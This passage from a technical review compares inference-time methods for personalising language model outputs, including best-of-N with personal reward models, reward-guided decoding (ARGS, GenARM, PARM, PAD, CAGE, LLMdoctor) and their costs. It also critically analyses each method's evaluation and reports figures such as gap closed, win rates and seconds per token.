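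Zhang and He tested the parts of the method separately on headlines. With 30 candidates, squared error scored 0.139 with or without the ranking loss. The variance loss scored 0.156 alone and 0.179 with the ranking loss. The predicted variance helped only in training. When they also used it to select answers, for example by penalising uncertain ones, the results were the same or worse.

With this training, no user's reward model collapsed on any task, and the average share of prompts ranked backwards fell from 25% to 6%. Titles remained difficult, with 22% of prompts ranked backwards. The scores below are for 30 answers with only a description of the user in the prompt. The last column is the share of the gap between random and perfect selection that the variance-learning model closed.

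| Task | Random | Pooled | Personal, squared error | Personal, learned variance | Perfect | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.170 | 0.218 | 55% |
| Titles | 0.381 | 0.376 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.477 | 51% |
| Abstracts | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.248 | 0.261 | 0.271 | 63% |
| Reddit posts | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.213 | 0.226 | 65% |
| Product reviews | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.175 | 0.194 | 0.203 | 76% |

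With both a description and examples in the prompt, the model closed 60% to 84% of the gap. The range of 51% to 84% that Zhang and He report covers the two set-ups together. In the main set-up, which had only examples in the prompt, best-of-N with five to ten answers also outscored a language model with a personal adapter on three of the five tasks.

### How far to trust the gain

The reward models learned to predict ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and Zhang and He judged them mainly by ROUGE. The evaluation is therefore partly circular, although the test prompts were new and the reward models never saw the user's text for them. The results mostly show that a model can learn to predict word overlap.

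One check scored each answer by how similar its sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, was to that of the reference text. On headlines, random choices scored 0.372, the pooled model's 0.348, the variance-learning model's 0.392 and the ROUGE oracle's 0.410. The variance-learning model again closed about half the gap between random choice and the oracle, and the pooled model again did worse than random. This is some evidence that the gain isn't peculiar to ROUGE, although both measures compare the answer with the same reference text.

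Zhang and He got less encouraging results when they gave a strong general-purpose language model the user's history and had it rate headlines from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated only weakly with ROUGE (0.10), and it ranked the user's real headline 12.7th out of 30 on average, where chance would give 15.5. They conclude that such judges can't recognise a person's style, but ROUGE may also miss much of what makes a headline good. Ratings from the users could settle this, but the study has none.

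The headline results are also inconsistent. In one appendix table, random selection scores 0.155, which makes the method's 0.179 a gain of 15.5%. Elsewhere, random selection scores about 0.128, and the same 0.179 is a gain of 39.3%. The judge model's choices score 0.144, which is worse than random selection in the appendix table but better than the random score reported elsewhere. In a separate stability test, no reward model was best at every N, although Zhang and He describe the ranking as the same throughout. The personal reward models probably help, but the size of the gain on headlines is uncertain.

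### Waiting time and total work

Generating the answers takes nearly all the time. On an H100 GPU, Zhang and He measured 1,498 milliseconds to generate one headline and 2.3 milliseconds to score it. Scoring thirty headlines takes 69 milliseconds, less than 5% of the time needed to generate one. That ratio depends on the texts being short and the reward model being much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter one that Ma and colleagues timed.

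Generating thirty headlines one after another would take about 45 seconds, but generating them in parallel can take close to the time needed for one. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes the latency of best-of-N as largely unaffected by N, as long as the answers fit on the hardware. In its tests, one H100 GPU could hold 120 answers at once, so generating 480 took either four GPUs or four times as long.

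The total work still grows almost in proportion to N, since the answers share only the processing of the prompt. Best-of-N also prevents streaming, where the answer appears word by word as the model writes it, because nothing can appear until the longest of the N answers is finished and scored. The delay hardly matters for a headline, but with streaming the user might have started reading a long explanation after a fraction of a second.

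### When more answers make the result worse

More sampling can also reduce quality. Zhang and He retrained the variance-learning reward model on part of each user's headline data. Random selection scored about 0.128.

| Share of training data | 5 answers | 15 answers | 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| 25% | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.138 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.179 |

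With half the data or less, the score was consistently lower with 30 answers than with 15, though the drops were within the variation between runs. Going from half to all of the data roughly quadrupled the gain over random selection, which is hard to explain because the reward model's overall correlation with ROUGE rose only from 0.89 to 0.92. Personal reward models seem to need a lot of data before best-of-N is worth the extra computation.

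The drops are probably due to the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the answer with the highest predicted score is often one the reward model has overrated, and the more answers it scores, the more chances it has to make a large mistake. A law with a fixed ρ can't account for the drops, because its curve never changes direction.

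Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √(N·ε²).

C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how rarely the frozen model produces the ideal answers. It is the ratio of an answer's ideal probability to its probability under the frozen model, averaged over ideal answers. In the mortgage example, if the ideal is always to return answer C, which the frozen model produces with probability 0.1, the coefficient is 1/0.1 = 10. The term C/N shrinks as N grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good answer.

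ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the frozen model's answers. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as before, so the average squared error on the answers it returns can be at most N·ε². Taking the square root gives the second term, which grows with N.

With a coverage coefficient of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is smallest at about 160 answers if ε is 0.01 and at about 54 if ε is 0.05. The omitted constants make these numbers unreliable, but the best number of answers still falls as the reward model becomes less accurate. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows with √N, so the second term isn't an artefact of the proof.

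Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, gives less weight to extreme rewards. The exact solution given at the beginning multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Pessimism instead multiplies it by (r−λ)/β, or by zero where that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add to one. Suppose the frozen model answers the mortgage question with nonsense once in a thousand tries, and the reward model wrongly scores the nonsense 10. With β = 1, the exponential rule returns the nonsense 91% of the time and the linear rule 1%. Best-of-N returns it 3% of the time with 30 answers and 63% with 1,000.

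To apply the linear rule, the system generates N answers, uses them to estimate λ, and goes through them one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. Huang and colleagues prove that beyond a certain N, extra answers can't push the result below a fixed guarantee. In a test on school mathematics problems with 8,192 answers and a weak reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but keep N very high for best-of-N.

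Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the number of answers, N, at which true quality peaks. They state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of true quality, the expected quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. As stated, this is too strong. Suppose an answer at percentile u of the reward model's scores has true quality 1 + u − 1.74u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The average of u^k for the best of N is N/(N+k), so the expected quality is 1.35 for one answer, 1.40 for two, 0.86 for fifty and 1.19 for a thousand, which means it changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true quality itself changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

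Khalaf and colleagues suggest two gentler versions of best-of-N. In soft best-of-N, the system picks among the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr), where r is an answer's reward. At λ = 0 the choice ignores the reward, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In best-of-Poisson, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the highest-scoring one. When rewards are expressed as percentiles, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of the exact KL-penalised solution with the same average reward.

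The HedgeTune procedure sets N, λ or the Poisson average from a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score. For soft best-of-N, for example, it searches for the λ at which the two scores are no longer correlated among the selected answers. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest, soft best-of-N with the right λ achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N when choosing from about 50 or more answers.

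For a single user, the true scores would have to come from that person's ratings, which a personalised system lacks. A developer could use a judge model to calibrate one setting for everybody, but Zhang and He's collapse rates suggest that the right setting differs a lot between users. Keeping N small, perhaps five to ten, is a cruder safeguard that needs no calibration and takes less compute.

### Generating fewer complete answers

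Best-of-N uses much of its computation to finish answers that were poor from the start. Sun and colleagues' speculative rejection method stops them early. It starts far more answers than the graphics card's memory could hold if all were finished. When the memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished answers and the system drops the lower-scoring half. The rest continue until the memory fills again.

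Speculative rejection works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 answers, Sun and colleagues found that an ideal score cut-off, applied after 256 tokens, would have kept the eventual winner and saved about 85% of the tokens. Nobody knows the ideal cut-off in advance. Even so, with one pair of models, speculative rejection on a single GPU matched the rewards that best-of-N reached with 16 to 32 GPUs, at similar latency.

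The gain also appeared with a different evaluator. GPT-4-Turbo preferred speculative rejection's answers to those of best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons on average, against 63% for best-of-3,840. For the one model already trained to follow instructions, speculative rejection's figure was only 55.5%. That model's answers were shorter, so there were fewer rounds of rejection. A personalised assistant would normally use such a model and generate perhaps ten to thirty answers. On an otherwise idle GPU, these would all fit in memory until they were complete, so the method would never reject any.

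*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that builds one answer piece by piece. The frozen model generates text until its uncertainty about the next token is high, which often happens where a new idea begins. The reward model then scores the text so far. If the score reaches a threshold, the system keeps the new piece. If the score is lower, the system may still keep the piece, with a probability that falls as the shortfall grows. Otherwise, the model generates another piece. The threshold rises as the answer gets longer.

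Cutting at these points helps because reward models are trained on complete answers and can inaccurately score text that breaks off mid-thought. Li and colleagues found that scores for pieces cut this way agreed more closely with whole-answer scores than scores for fixed-length pieces did. They report that their method takes about 70% less decoding time than earlier reward-guided methods. It would still be slower than ordinary generation, and each rejected piece adds to the user's wait because the next attempt can't start until the reward model has scored the last one.

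Madhow and colleagues also accept or reject at each step, and focus on how to set the threshold. Exact rejection sampling accepts a step with probability exp(v−B), where v is the step's estimated soft value and B is an upper limit on all possible values. If typical values are 5 below the limit, the system accepts only about one proposal in 150. Their learnable Chernoff baselines replace B with a learned limit that depends on the text so far. The value exceeds this limit with probability at most δ. A larger δ makes generation faster but less exact, and they prove a bound on the resulting error.

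On a two-dimensional toy problem, this method matched best-of-N with a seventh of the calls to the frozen model. On LLaDA, a language model that fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, the saving was 20% to 40% with a fixed prompt. The method can also add just a fraction of the compute needed for a single answer, whereas best-of-N at least doubles it. However, the system has to learn the value estimates and limits for each reward beforehand, so personal rewards would require training again for each user.

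None of these early-stopping experiments used a personal reward model. Such a model already has trouble ranking complete answers for the same user, and it would probably do worse on unfinished ones.

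## Guiding each token with a reward model

Speculative rejection and cascade reward sampling apply a reward model at intervals during generation, while reward-guided decoding applies one before every token. T-POP and Drift, which learn a new user's tastes from comparisons, both use reward-guided decoding.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced the form that later work builds on. At each step, the frozen model gives a probability for every possible next token. ARGS keeps the k most likely ones, usually 10, adds each to the text so far, and runs the reward model on the resulting fragments. It then picks the token v with the highest value of

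log π(v | x, y_<t) + λ · r(x, y_<t, v),

where x is the prompt and y_<t is the answer up to this point. The weight λ plays the part of 1/β in the KL-penalised objective, and λ = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the first word of the mortgage answer could be "There", with a log-probability of −0.5 (61%), or "You", with −1.2 (30%). The reward model scores the two openings 0.1 and 0.6 for this user. With λ = 1, the totals are −0.4 and −0.6, so ARGS picks "There". With λ = 2, they are −0.3 and 0.0, so it picks "You". The choice switches at λ = 1.4, where the weighted reward advantage (1.4 × 0.5) equals the log-probability disadvantage of 0.7. ARGS never picks a token outside the top k, however large λ is, so a high reward can't lead it to choose a word that makes no sense.

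Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The frozen model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and answers had at most 128 tokens. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with always choosing the most likely token, but the reward model that guided the answers also scored them. Even this score fell when λ was too large.

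As a more independent check, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts. In 64.33% of comparisons, it rated ARGS's answer at least as good as the answer from always picking the most likely token. Against ordinary random sampling from the top 40 tokens, the figure was 54.33%. Both figures count ties in ARGS's favour, so if about 9% of the comparisons with ordinary sampling were ties, the two methods won equally often. ARGS was therefore clearly better than always picking the most likely token, which is a weak way of decoding, but at most slightly better than ordinary sampling.

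### Scoring an answer that isn't finished

ARGS scores partial answers with a reward model trained on complete ones. The score should reflect how good the answer is likely to become, which the soft value function measures, but the reward model scores a partial answer as if it ended there.

The two can differ a lot. For the user who wants three sentences and a worked sum, a good first sentence with no numbers is a poor complete answer because it has no sum. A reward for brevity, in contrast, scores every opening highly, because every answer is short at the beginning. It hardly distinguishes between openings and starts to matter only when the answer is already too long.

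Li and colleagues' solution, which is to break the text where an idea ends, may not work for longer answers. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that, for answers longer than 128 tokens, the score of the first third correlated only weakly with the score of the whole answer, even when the first third was semantically complete.

A system can avoid scoring fragments by completing the answer from each candidate token and scoring the results, but this takes a great deal of computation. Transfer-Q reduces the computation by continuing each of 10 candidates for only 20 tokens. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) timed these methods on one graphics card, using a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and a reward model of the same size. Transfer-Q took 130.53 seconds to produce 128 tokens, while ARGS took 7.74. Cascade reward sampling took 87.09 seconds, eleven times as long as ARGS, although Li and colleagues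 had reported that it was much faster than earlier reward-guided methods. Differences in implementation may explain the conflicting results.

### GenARM: a reward for every token

Xu and colleagues' own method, GenARM, changes the reward model so that it scores tokens directly. It defines the reward of an answer as

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π_r is a second language model. A language model already produces a log-probability for every token in its vocabulary, so one forward pass of π_r gives the reward of every possible next token.

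Training uses ordinary preference pairs. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the other one, it minimises

−log σ( β_r Σ_t log π_r(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) − β_r Σ_t log π_r(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t) ),

where β_r is a scaling constant. Each pair still says only which whole answer was better, and training has to work out which tokens made the difference. Unlike the DPO loss, this one doesn't contain the frozen model's probabilities, so a developer can pair the same reward model with different frozen models. Training took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for an ordinary reward model of the same size.

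Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability loses no generality, even though probabilities must add up to one, because every reward has an equivalent in that form. For any reward r, define π_r(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_z exp(r(x,z)), where z runs over all possible answers. Then log π_r differs from r only by the logarithm of the denominator, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Shifting every answer's reward by the same amount changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the KL-penalised solution.

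To get the sampling rule, put the new reward into the logarithm of the exact solution:

log π*(y|x) = −log Z(x) + Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + (1/β) Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t).

Apart from Z, everything is now a sum over tokens. GenARM takes the terms one token at a time and draws the next token with probability proportional to

π(y_t | x, y_<t) · π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)^(1/β).

Each token needs one pass of the frozen model and one of the reward model.

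This last step is an approximation. In the mortgage example, the frozen model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A perfectly trained π_r (with β_r = 1) would give them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Answer A begins with "There" and the others with "You", so with β = 1 the first-word weights are 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054 for "There" and 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 for "You". GenARM would therefore choose "You" 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the exact solution.

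The rule overshoots because it ignores the words that come later. After "You", the frozen model favours B and the reward model favours C, and this disagreement reduces the total weight of the answers that begin with "You". The exact solution accounts for that reduction when choosing the first word, but GenARM normalises each step separately and so leaves it out. The expressiveness proof is about whole answers, so it doesn't rule out this error.

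In practice GenARM did well. Xu and colleagues repeated the HH-RLHF test with GPT-4 as the judge:

| GenARM against | GenARM won | Tie | GenARM lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| Cascade reward sampling | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

With only 300 prompts, GenARM's small lead over DPO could easily be chance, but matching fine-tuning with a frozen model is still a good result. GenARM took 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS. The times are close because ARGS's ten fragments differ only in their last token, so the reward model can process them as one batch.

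Xu and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 prompts, a judge model compared each answer with one from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences. GenARM closed more than 70% of the gap between the large model and a version of it fine-tuned with DPO. In the same comparison, ARGS produced gibberish at λ = 1.5, the setting Khanov and colleagues had used for short answers, so Xu and colleagues lowered λ to 0.4. The failure is consistent with errors in scoring fragments building up over a long answer.

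GenARM's advantage over best-of-16 was less clear. GenARM won when the judge compared the two methods directly. But when the reference answers came from GPT-4 and the score corrected for length, best-of-16 did better than both GenARM and the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's much shorter answers.

### Several preferences at once

For J separate preferences, GenARM trains J reward models and weights them for each user. The next token's probability is then proportional to

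π(y_t | x, y_<t) · Π_i π_r,i(y_t | x, y_<t)^(α_i/β),

where α_i is the weight this user puts on preference i. Changing the weights needs no training, but every extra preference needs another reward model running at every token.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replaced these with one reward model that takes the weights as an input. Their method starts from a low-rank adapter, which adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to each of the model's large weight matrices. PARM puts a small square matrix between them:

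θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B W(α) A.

Here θ₀ is the original weight matrix, s is a scaling factor, and α is the list of preference weights. In the experiments, W was only 8 by 8. Half of its rows and columns were the same for everyone, to capture what the preferences share, and a linear function of α filled in a 4-by-4 block for the rest. Changing a user's preference weights therefore changed 16 numbers per adapted matrix. During training, the system repeatedly draws a random α, computes the preference loss for each objective, and minimises the average of these losses, weighted by α.

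Lin and colleagues compared the two methods across many settings of the preference weights, using separate reward models to score the answers. Hypervolume measures the range of score combinations that at least one setting matches or beats. The mean inner product is the average of the user's weighted score, Σ α_i r_i.

| Preferences | Frozen model | Reward model | Hypervolume, GenARM / PARM | Mean inner product, GenARM / PARM |
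|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 7B | 7B | 99.3 / 113.4 | 0.80 / 2.59 |
| Helpful, harmless | 65B | 7B | 114.8 / 121.7 | 1.81 / 3.46 |
| Helpful, harmless, humorous | 7B | 1.1B | 44.4 / 82.1 | 0.93 / 1.42 |

Lin and colleagues interpret the mean inner product as a measure of how closely answers match the user's weights. It is a poor measure of this, because a method that ignored the weights and always gave an answer scoring 3 on every quality would also get a mean inner product of 3. Some of PARM's lead could therefore come from better answers in general.

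In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later trained GenARM and PARM from the official code, tested them on helpfulness and harmlessness, and did not reproduce PARM's lead. GenARM scored slightly higher than PARM on hypervolume (110.7 against 102.6) and about the same on the mean inner product (0.506 against 0.502). With a 65-billion-parameter frozen model, GenARM led by more. It is therefore unclear whether one joint reward model gives better answers than several separate ones, though the joint model needs less computation.

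Chen and colleagues' own method, CAGE, treats each preference as a player in a game. For every candidate token, player j offers an incentive between zero and α_j q_j, where q_j is the token's reward under preference j. CAGE reweights the frozen model's next-token distribution by the exponential of each token's total incentive. Each player tries to make its high-reward tokens more likely while giving out as little incentive as possible. A numerical solver adjusts the incentives until they stop changing, and repeats this for every token generated.

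With the 7-billion-parameter model, CAGE reached a hypervolume of 261.3. This is 129% above the best baseline in the paper's table, although Chen and colleagues call it an improvement of more than 200%. Reducing the number of candidate tokens from 50 to 10 raised the hypervolume to 313.0, so the measure is sensitive to settings. With three preferences, CAGE's hypervolume was only slightly higher than GenARM's (7.26 against 7.17), and GenARM was better at trading harmlessness against humour. The evaluation may also be circular. Chen and colleagues describe using the same two reward models for the initial rewards and the final scores, although in an appendix they describe guidance from GenARM's reward models instead.

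### PAD: separating the user from the text

PARM and GenARM fix the list of preferences in advance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, tried to handle preferences that the reward model had not met in training. Like PReF, PAD writes a reward as a weighted sum of features, but it does so for each token:

R(p, s, a) = w_p · φ(s, a).

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, φ is a list of features, and w_p holds the weights for preference p. The total future reward is w_p · ψ(s, a), where ψ is the expected sum of the features from this token to the end of the answer. Reinforcement-learning researchers call ψ the successor features. ψ depends on how the text is likely to continue, but not on the user's preferences.

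In the mortgage example, suppose the features are brevity and a worked sum. After "There", the frozen model always writes the long answer without a sum, so ψ = (0, 0). After "You", the answer is always short and has a sum one time in four, so ψ = (1, 0.25). A user with weights (1, 1) values "You" at 1.25 and "There" at 0. A user with weights (−1, 2), who likes long answers with sums, values "You" at −0.5 and "There" at 0, and so should get "There". The system needs to learn ψ only once to serve both users.

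The implemented version of PAD uses a language model with 8 billion parameters as the reward model. Its features are the changes in its log-probabilities from before training to after. Chen and colleagues first trained the features with the weights on them held fixed, then froze the features and trained an extra layer to turn a written preference into weights. During generation, PAD takes the frozen base model's ten most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward, as ARGS does.

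On the P-Soups prompts, GPT-4 preferred PAD's answers over the unguided model's 84% of the time when the user wanted one quality (helpful, harmless or humorous). Stating the preference in the prompt beat the unguided model 78% of the time. With all three qualities requested at once, PAD won 78% of the time and prompting 76%. On the HelpSteer2 prompts, PAD won 80% and prompting 75% for one quality, and 69% and 60% for three. When all three were requested on HelpSteer2, PAD's answers beat the unguided model's on helpfulness only 43% of the time, so some of the gain in the other qualities came from making answers less helpful.

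PAD looks much stronger when judged by reward-model scores. On P-Soups, it raised the average over the three qualities from 0.32 to 1.28, while the average with prompting was 0.30. About five sixths of PAD's rise came from humour, where the score went from −0.93 to 1.50. GPT-4's ratings for humour were also higher for PAD, but by a smaller margin (88% against 74% for prompting).

Chen and colleagues then tested eight combinations of preferences built from qualities absent from the training data, such as "expert" and "creative". PAD had a higher win rate than prompting on all eight. A theorem in the paper bounds the loss on a new preference by the distance between that preference's weights and the nearest weights seen in training. This fits the result, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a preference far from those seen in training. The simulated users were combinations of stated qualities,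 so the tests don't show whether PAD can serve a person whose tastes are hard to name.

PAD took two to three times as long as ordinary decoding on an H100 and needed an extra 17 gigabytes of memory, roughly the size of its reward model. That is a lot of extra time and memory for a gain of 2 to 9 percentage points over prompting.

### LLMdoctor: finding the tokens that matter

GenARM learns token rewards from labels that show only which answer in each pair is preferred. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, argue that this assigns credit poorly among tokens, because training can raise the reward of neutral words such as "and" to increase the preferred answer's total reward. Their method first looks for the tokens that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

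The system runs the frozen model on each training answer twice, once with an instruction to be helpful and once with an instruction to be unhelpful. For each token, it takes the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities, divides it by the average difference in that answer, and applies tanh to get a score between 0 and 1. Tokens that score below a threshold get no reward. The rest get a positive reward if people preferred the answer and a negative one if they didn't.

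Suppose three tokens have differences of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 and applying tanh gives 0.99, 0.36 and 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first token gets a reward. The absolute value discards the direction of the difference, which is a weakness because a word that the unhelpful instruction made more likely still earns a positive reward if it appears in a preferred answer.

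Shen and colleagues next train a small "doctor" model on these rewards. For every stretch of tokens in every answer, the loss pushes the doctor's probability towards the ratio of the text's estimated value at the end of the stretch to its estimated value at the start. This is meant to spread probability over several good continuations instead of concentrating it on one. During generation, the system raises the two models' probabilities to powers and multiplies them, as GenARM does.

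On the HH-RLHF test, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as half, LLMdoctor scored 62.1% against GenARM and 61.0% against DPO. When it was trained without the loss over stretches of text, its score against DPO fell to 53.2%, so that loss accounts for most of its advantage. When a 7-billion-parameter doctor model guided a 70-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 82.5%, effectively the same as DPO's 82.0%.

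Shen and colleagues also argue that GenARM's performance is limited because the large model ends up imitating the small reward model. This follows from the sampling rule only when the reward has a very large weight. At moderate weights, the frozen model's own probabilities still affect every choice, and LLMdoctor's rule has the same form. LLMdoctor's experiments concern general helpfulness and safety, not individual users. A developer could in principle replace the helpful and unhelpful instructions with descriptions of one person's likes and dislikes, much as Drift does, but would then have to train a doctor model for each person or each quality.

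### What each token costs

Chen and colleagues' CAGE paper has the most direct comparison of computing requirements, covering three methods. Each method guided the same 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics card, with two preferences and answers of up to 512 tokens.

| Method | Forward passes per token | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PARM | 2 | 14.3 |
| GenARM | 3 | 22.3 |
| CAGE | 3, plus the solver | 67.0 |

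For PARM and GenARM, time is nearly proportional to the number of passes per token, and each one adds a little over 7 seconds. Unguided generation needs only one pass per token, so it should take about 7 seconds, though the paper has no timing for it. Compared with that estimate, PARM would take about 2 times as long, GenARM 3 times and CAGE 9 times. CAGE's solver alone takes 45 of its 67 seconds.

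GenARM needs one pass for the frozen model and one for each preference, so the six base rewards that PReF could usefully fit would take seven passes. PARM always needs two passes, but adding a preference means retraining its reward model, whereas GenARM only needs one more reward model.

Each extra pass slows generation more when the reward model is larger. In Lin and colleagues' test with three preferences, the frozen model had 7 billion parameters and each reward model 1.1 billion. Per token, GenARM therefore ran 10.3 billion parameters and PARM 8.1 billion, a ratio of 1.27. Generating 512 tokens took 48.39 and 38.96 seconds, a ratio of 1.24. The speedup that Lin and colleagues claim for PARM, a factor equal to the number of preferences, applies only to the reward models' share of the work. Small reward models also helped ARGS. With a 2.7-billion-parameter frozen model and reward models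 of at most 350 million, Khanov and colleagues measured a 1.9-fold slowdown at k = 10.

These delays add directly to latency, because in token-by-token guidance the frozen model can't start on the next token until the system has chosen the current one. An extra 20 milliseconds per token adds 6 seconds to a 300-token answer. Best-of-N can generate its answers in parallel, so its extra work doesn't have to add waiting time. With GenARM or PARM, a second processor can run the reward model at the same time as the frozen model, because both need only the text so far. This removes most of the extra wait but uses twice the hardware. ARGS gains less from a second processor, because its reward model can't score the candidates until the frozen model has proposed them.

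Unlike best-of-N, token-by-token guidance lets the user start reading at once, because the system never revises a token it has generated. At the 512-token limit, PARM's speed works out to about 36 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads, and CAGE's to about 8, not far above normal reading speed. The delay matters more when another program has to wait for the whole answer.

In the CAGE comparison, every method used about 15 gigabytes of memory, because the reward models were small adapters on the frozen model's own weights. PAD uses a separate reward model, which roughly doubles the memory needed for weights and also has to store its own intermediate results for every conversation in progress.

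All of these methods need the frozen model's token probabilities. ARGS and PAD need them for the top k candidates, and GenARM, PARM and LLMdoctor need them for every token they might choose. The last three work most simply when both models divide text into the same tokens, because they multiply probabilities token by token. None of these methods can be used with a service that returns only finished text. If the service returns probabilities for a few top tokens, a developer could run a version of ARGS from outside, but would need a new request for every token. In practice, these methods are for people who run the model themselves, including the companies that own closed models.

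Putting a few of the user's past choices in the prompt doesn't require token probabilities or a reward model. Neither Khanov and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared their methods with this approach.

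## Reward guidance tested against examples in the prompt

Rezk and colleagues made the missing comparison between reward guidance and examples in the prompt. They guided frozen models token by token with nine reward models, six of them personal, and separately prompted the models with eight retrieved examples of the user's past choices. With models of 3 or 7 billion parameters, the examples produced better text than guidance from any of the reward models.

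### Ranking answers and writing them

Rezk and colleagues scored each method by reward accuracy, policy accuracy and word overlap with the user's own text. Policy accuracy ranks answers by the score that ARGS uses to pick tokens, added up over the whole answer:

S(y) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ · r(x, y_<t, y_t)].

Suppose a user prefers a mortgage answer with a worked sum to an equally short one without it. The reward model scores the complete answers 2 and 1, so reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. But the sum comes in the last sentence, so the partial answers before it score about the same. If the weighted token rewards add up to 22 and 21, and the frozen model's log-probabilities are −60 and −50, then adding the two gives an S of −38 for the preferred answer and −29 for the other, so policy accuracy counts the pair as wrong.

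The measure of word overlap was ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, here on a scale from 0 to 100. If both texts are ten-word titles, each shared word adds 10 points.

Policy accuracy is harder to interpret because it scores answers by the sum of their token log-probabilities for guided methods, but by the average for the frozen model, with or without examples in the prompt. Only the sum penalises long answers, so some of the differences between guided and unguided models may reflect length.

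The tests used three datasets. Each method learned from one group of people what users have in common, then adapted to new users, with some of the new users' pairs held back for testing.

| Dataset | Content | New users | Pairs per new user | Reward model | Frozen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts, with two opposite tastes in style | 31 | 100 | 135M | 135M to 1.7B |
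| PRISM | Replies from real people's conversations | 139 | 14.5 | 0.5B | 0.5B to 7B |
| Pref-LaMP | Titles of research papers | 126 | 49 | 0.5B | 0.5B to 7B |

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP themselves. For each abstract, the preferred title is the one its author wrote, and the rejected title comes from another paper with a similar abstract. In an earlier version, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could recognise the machine-written text without learning anything about preferences.

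### Reward accuracy was a poor guide

With the 1.7-billion-parameter model on TLDR, only LoRe made the combined score better at ranking answers than the frozen model alone. MPU trains a small separate network for each user, while the pooled model learns from all users' choices together.

| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
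| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| None | – | 64.6% |

Kendall's τ measures how well the two columns agree. It is the share of pairs of methods that both columns rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.31 with the smallest frozen model and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger ones, so the columns agreed on about two thirds of the pairs at best, and otherwise on just over half. The comparison covered only eight methods, so these correlations are imprecise, but they give no reason to choose a reward model for guidance by its accuracy.

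LoRe's success shows that reward guidance can work, at least for ranking. TLDR suits LoRe well because the users have only two kinds of taste and each new user supplies 100 pairs. MPU probably fell from 77% to 55% because its reward model had to score unfinished summaries. The model ranked complete summaries fairly well, but its scores for unfinished ones were almost useless.

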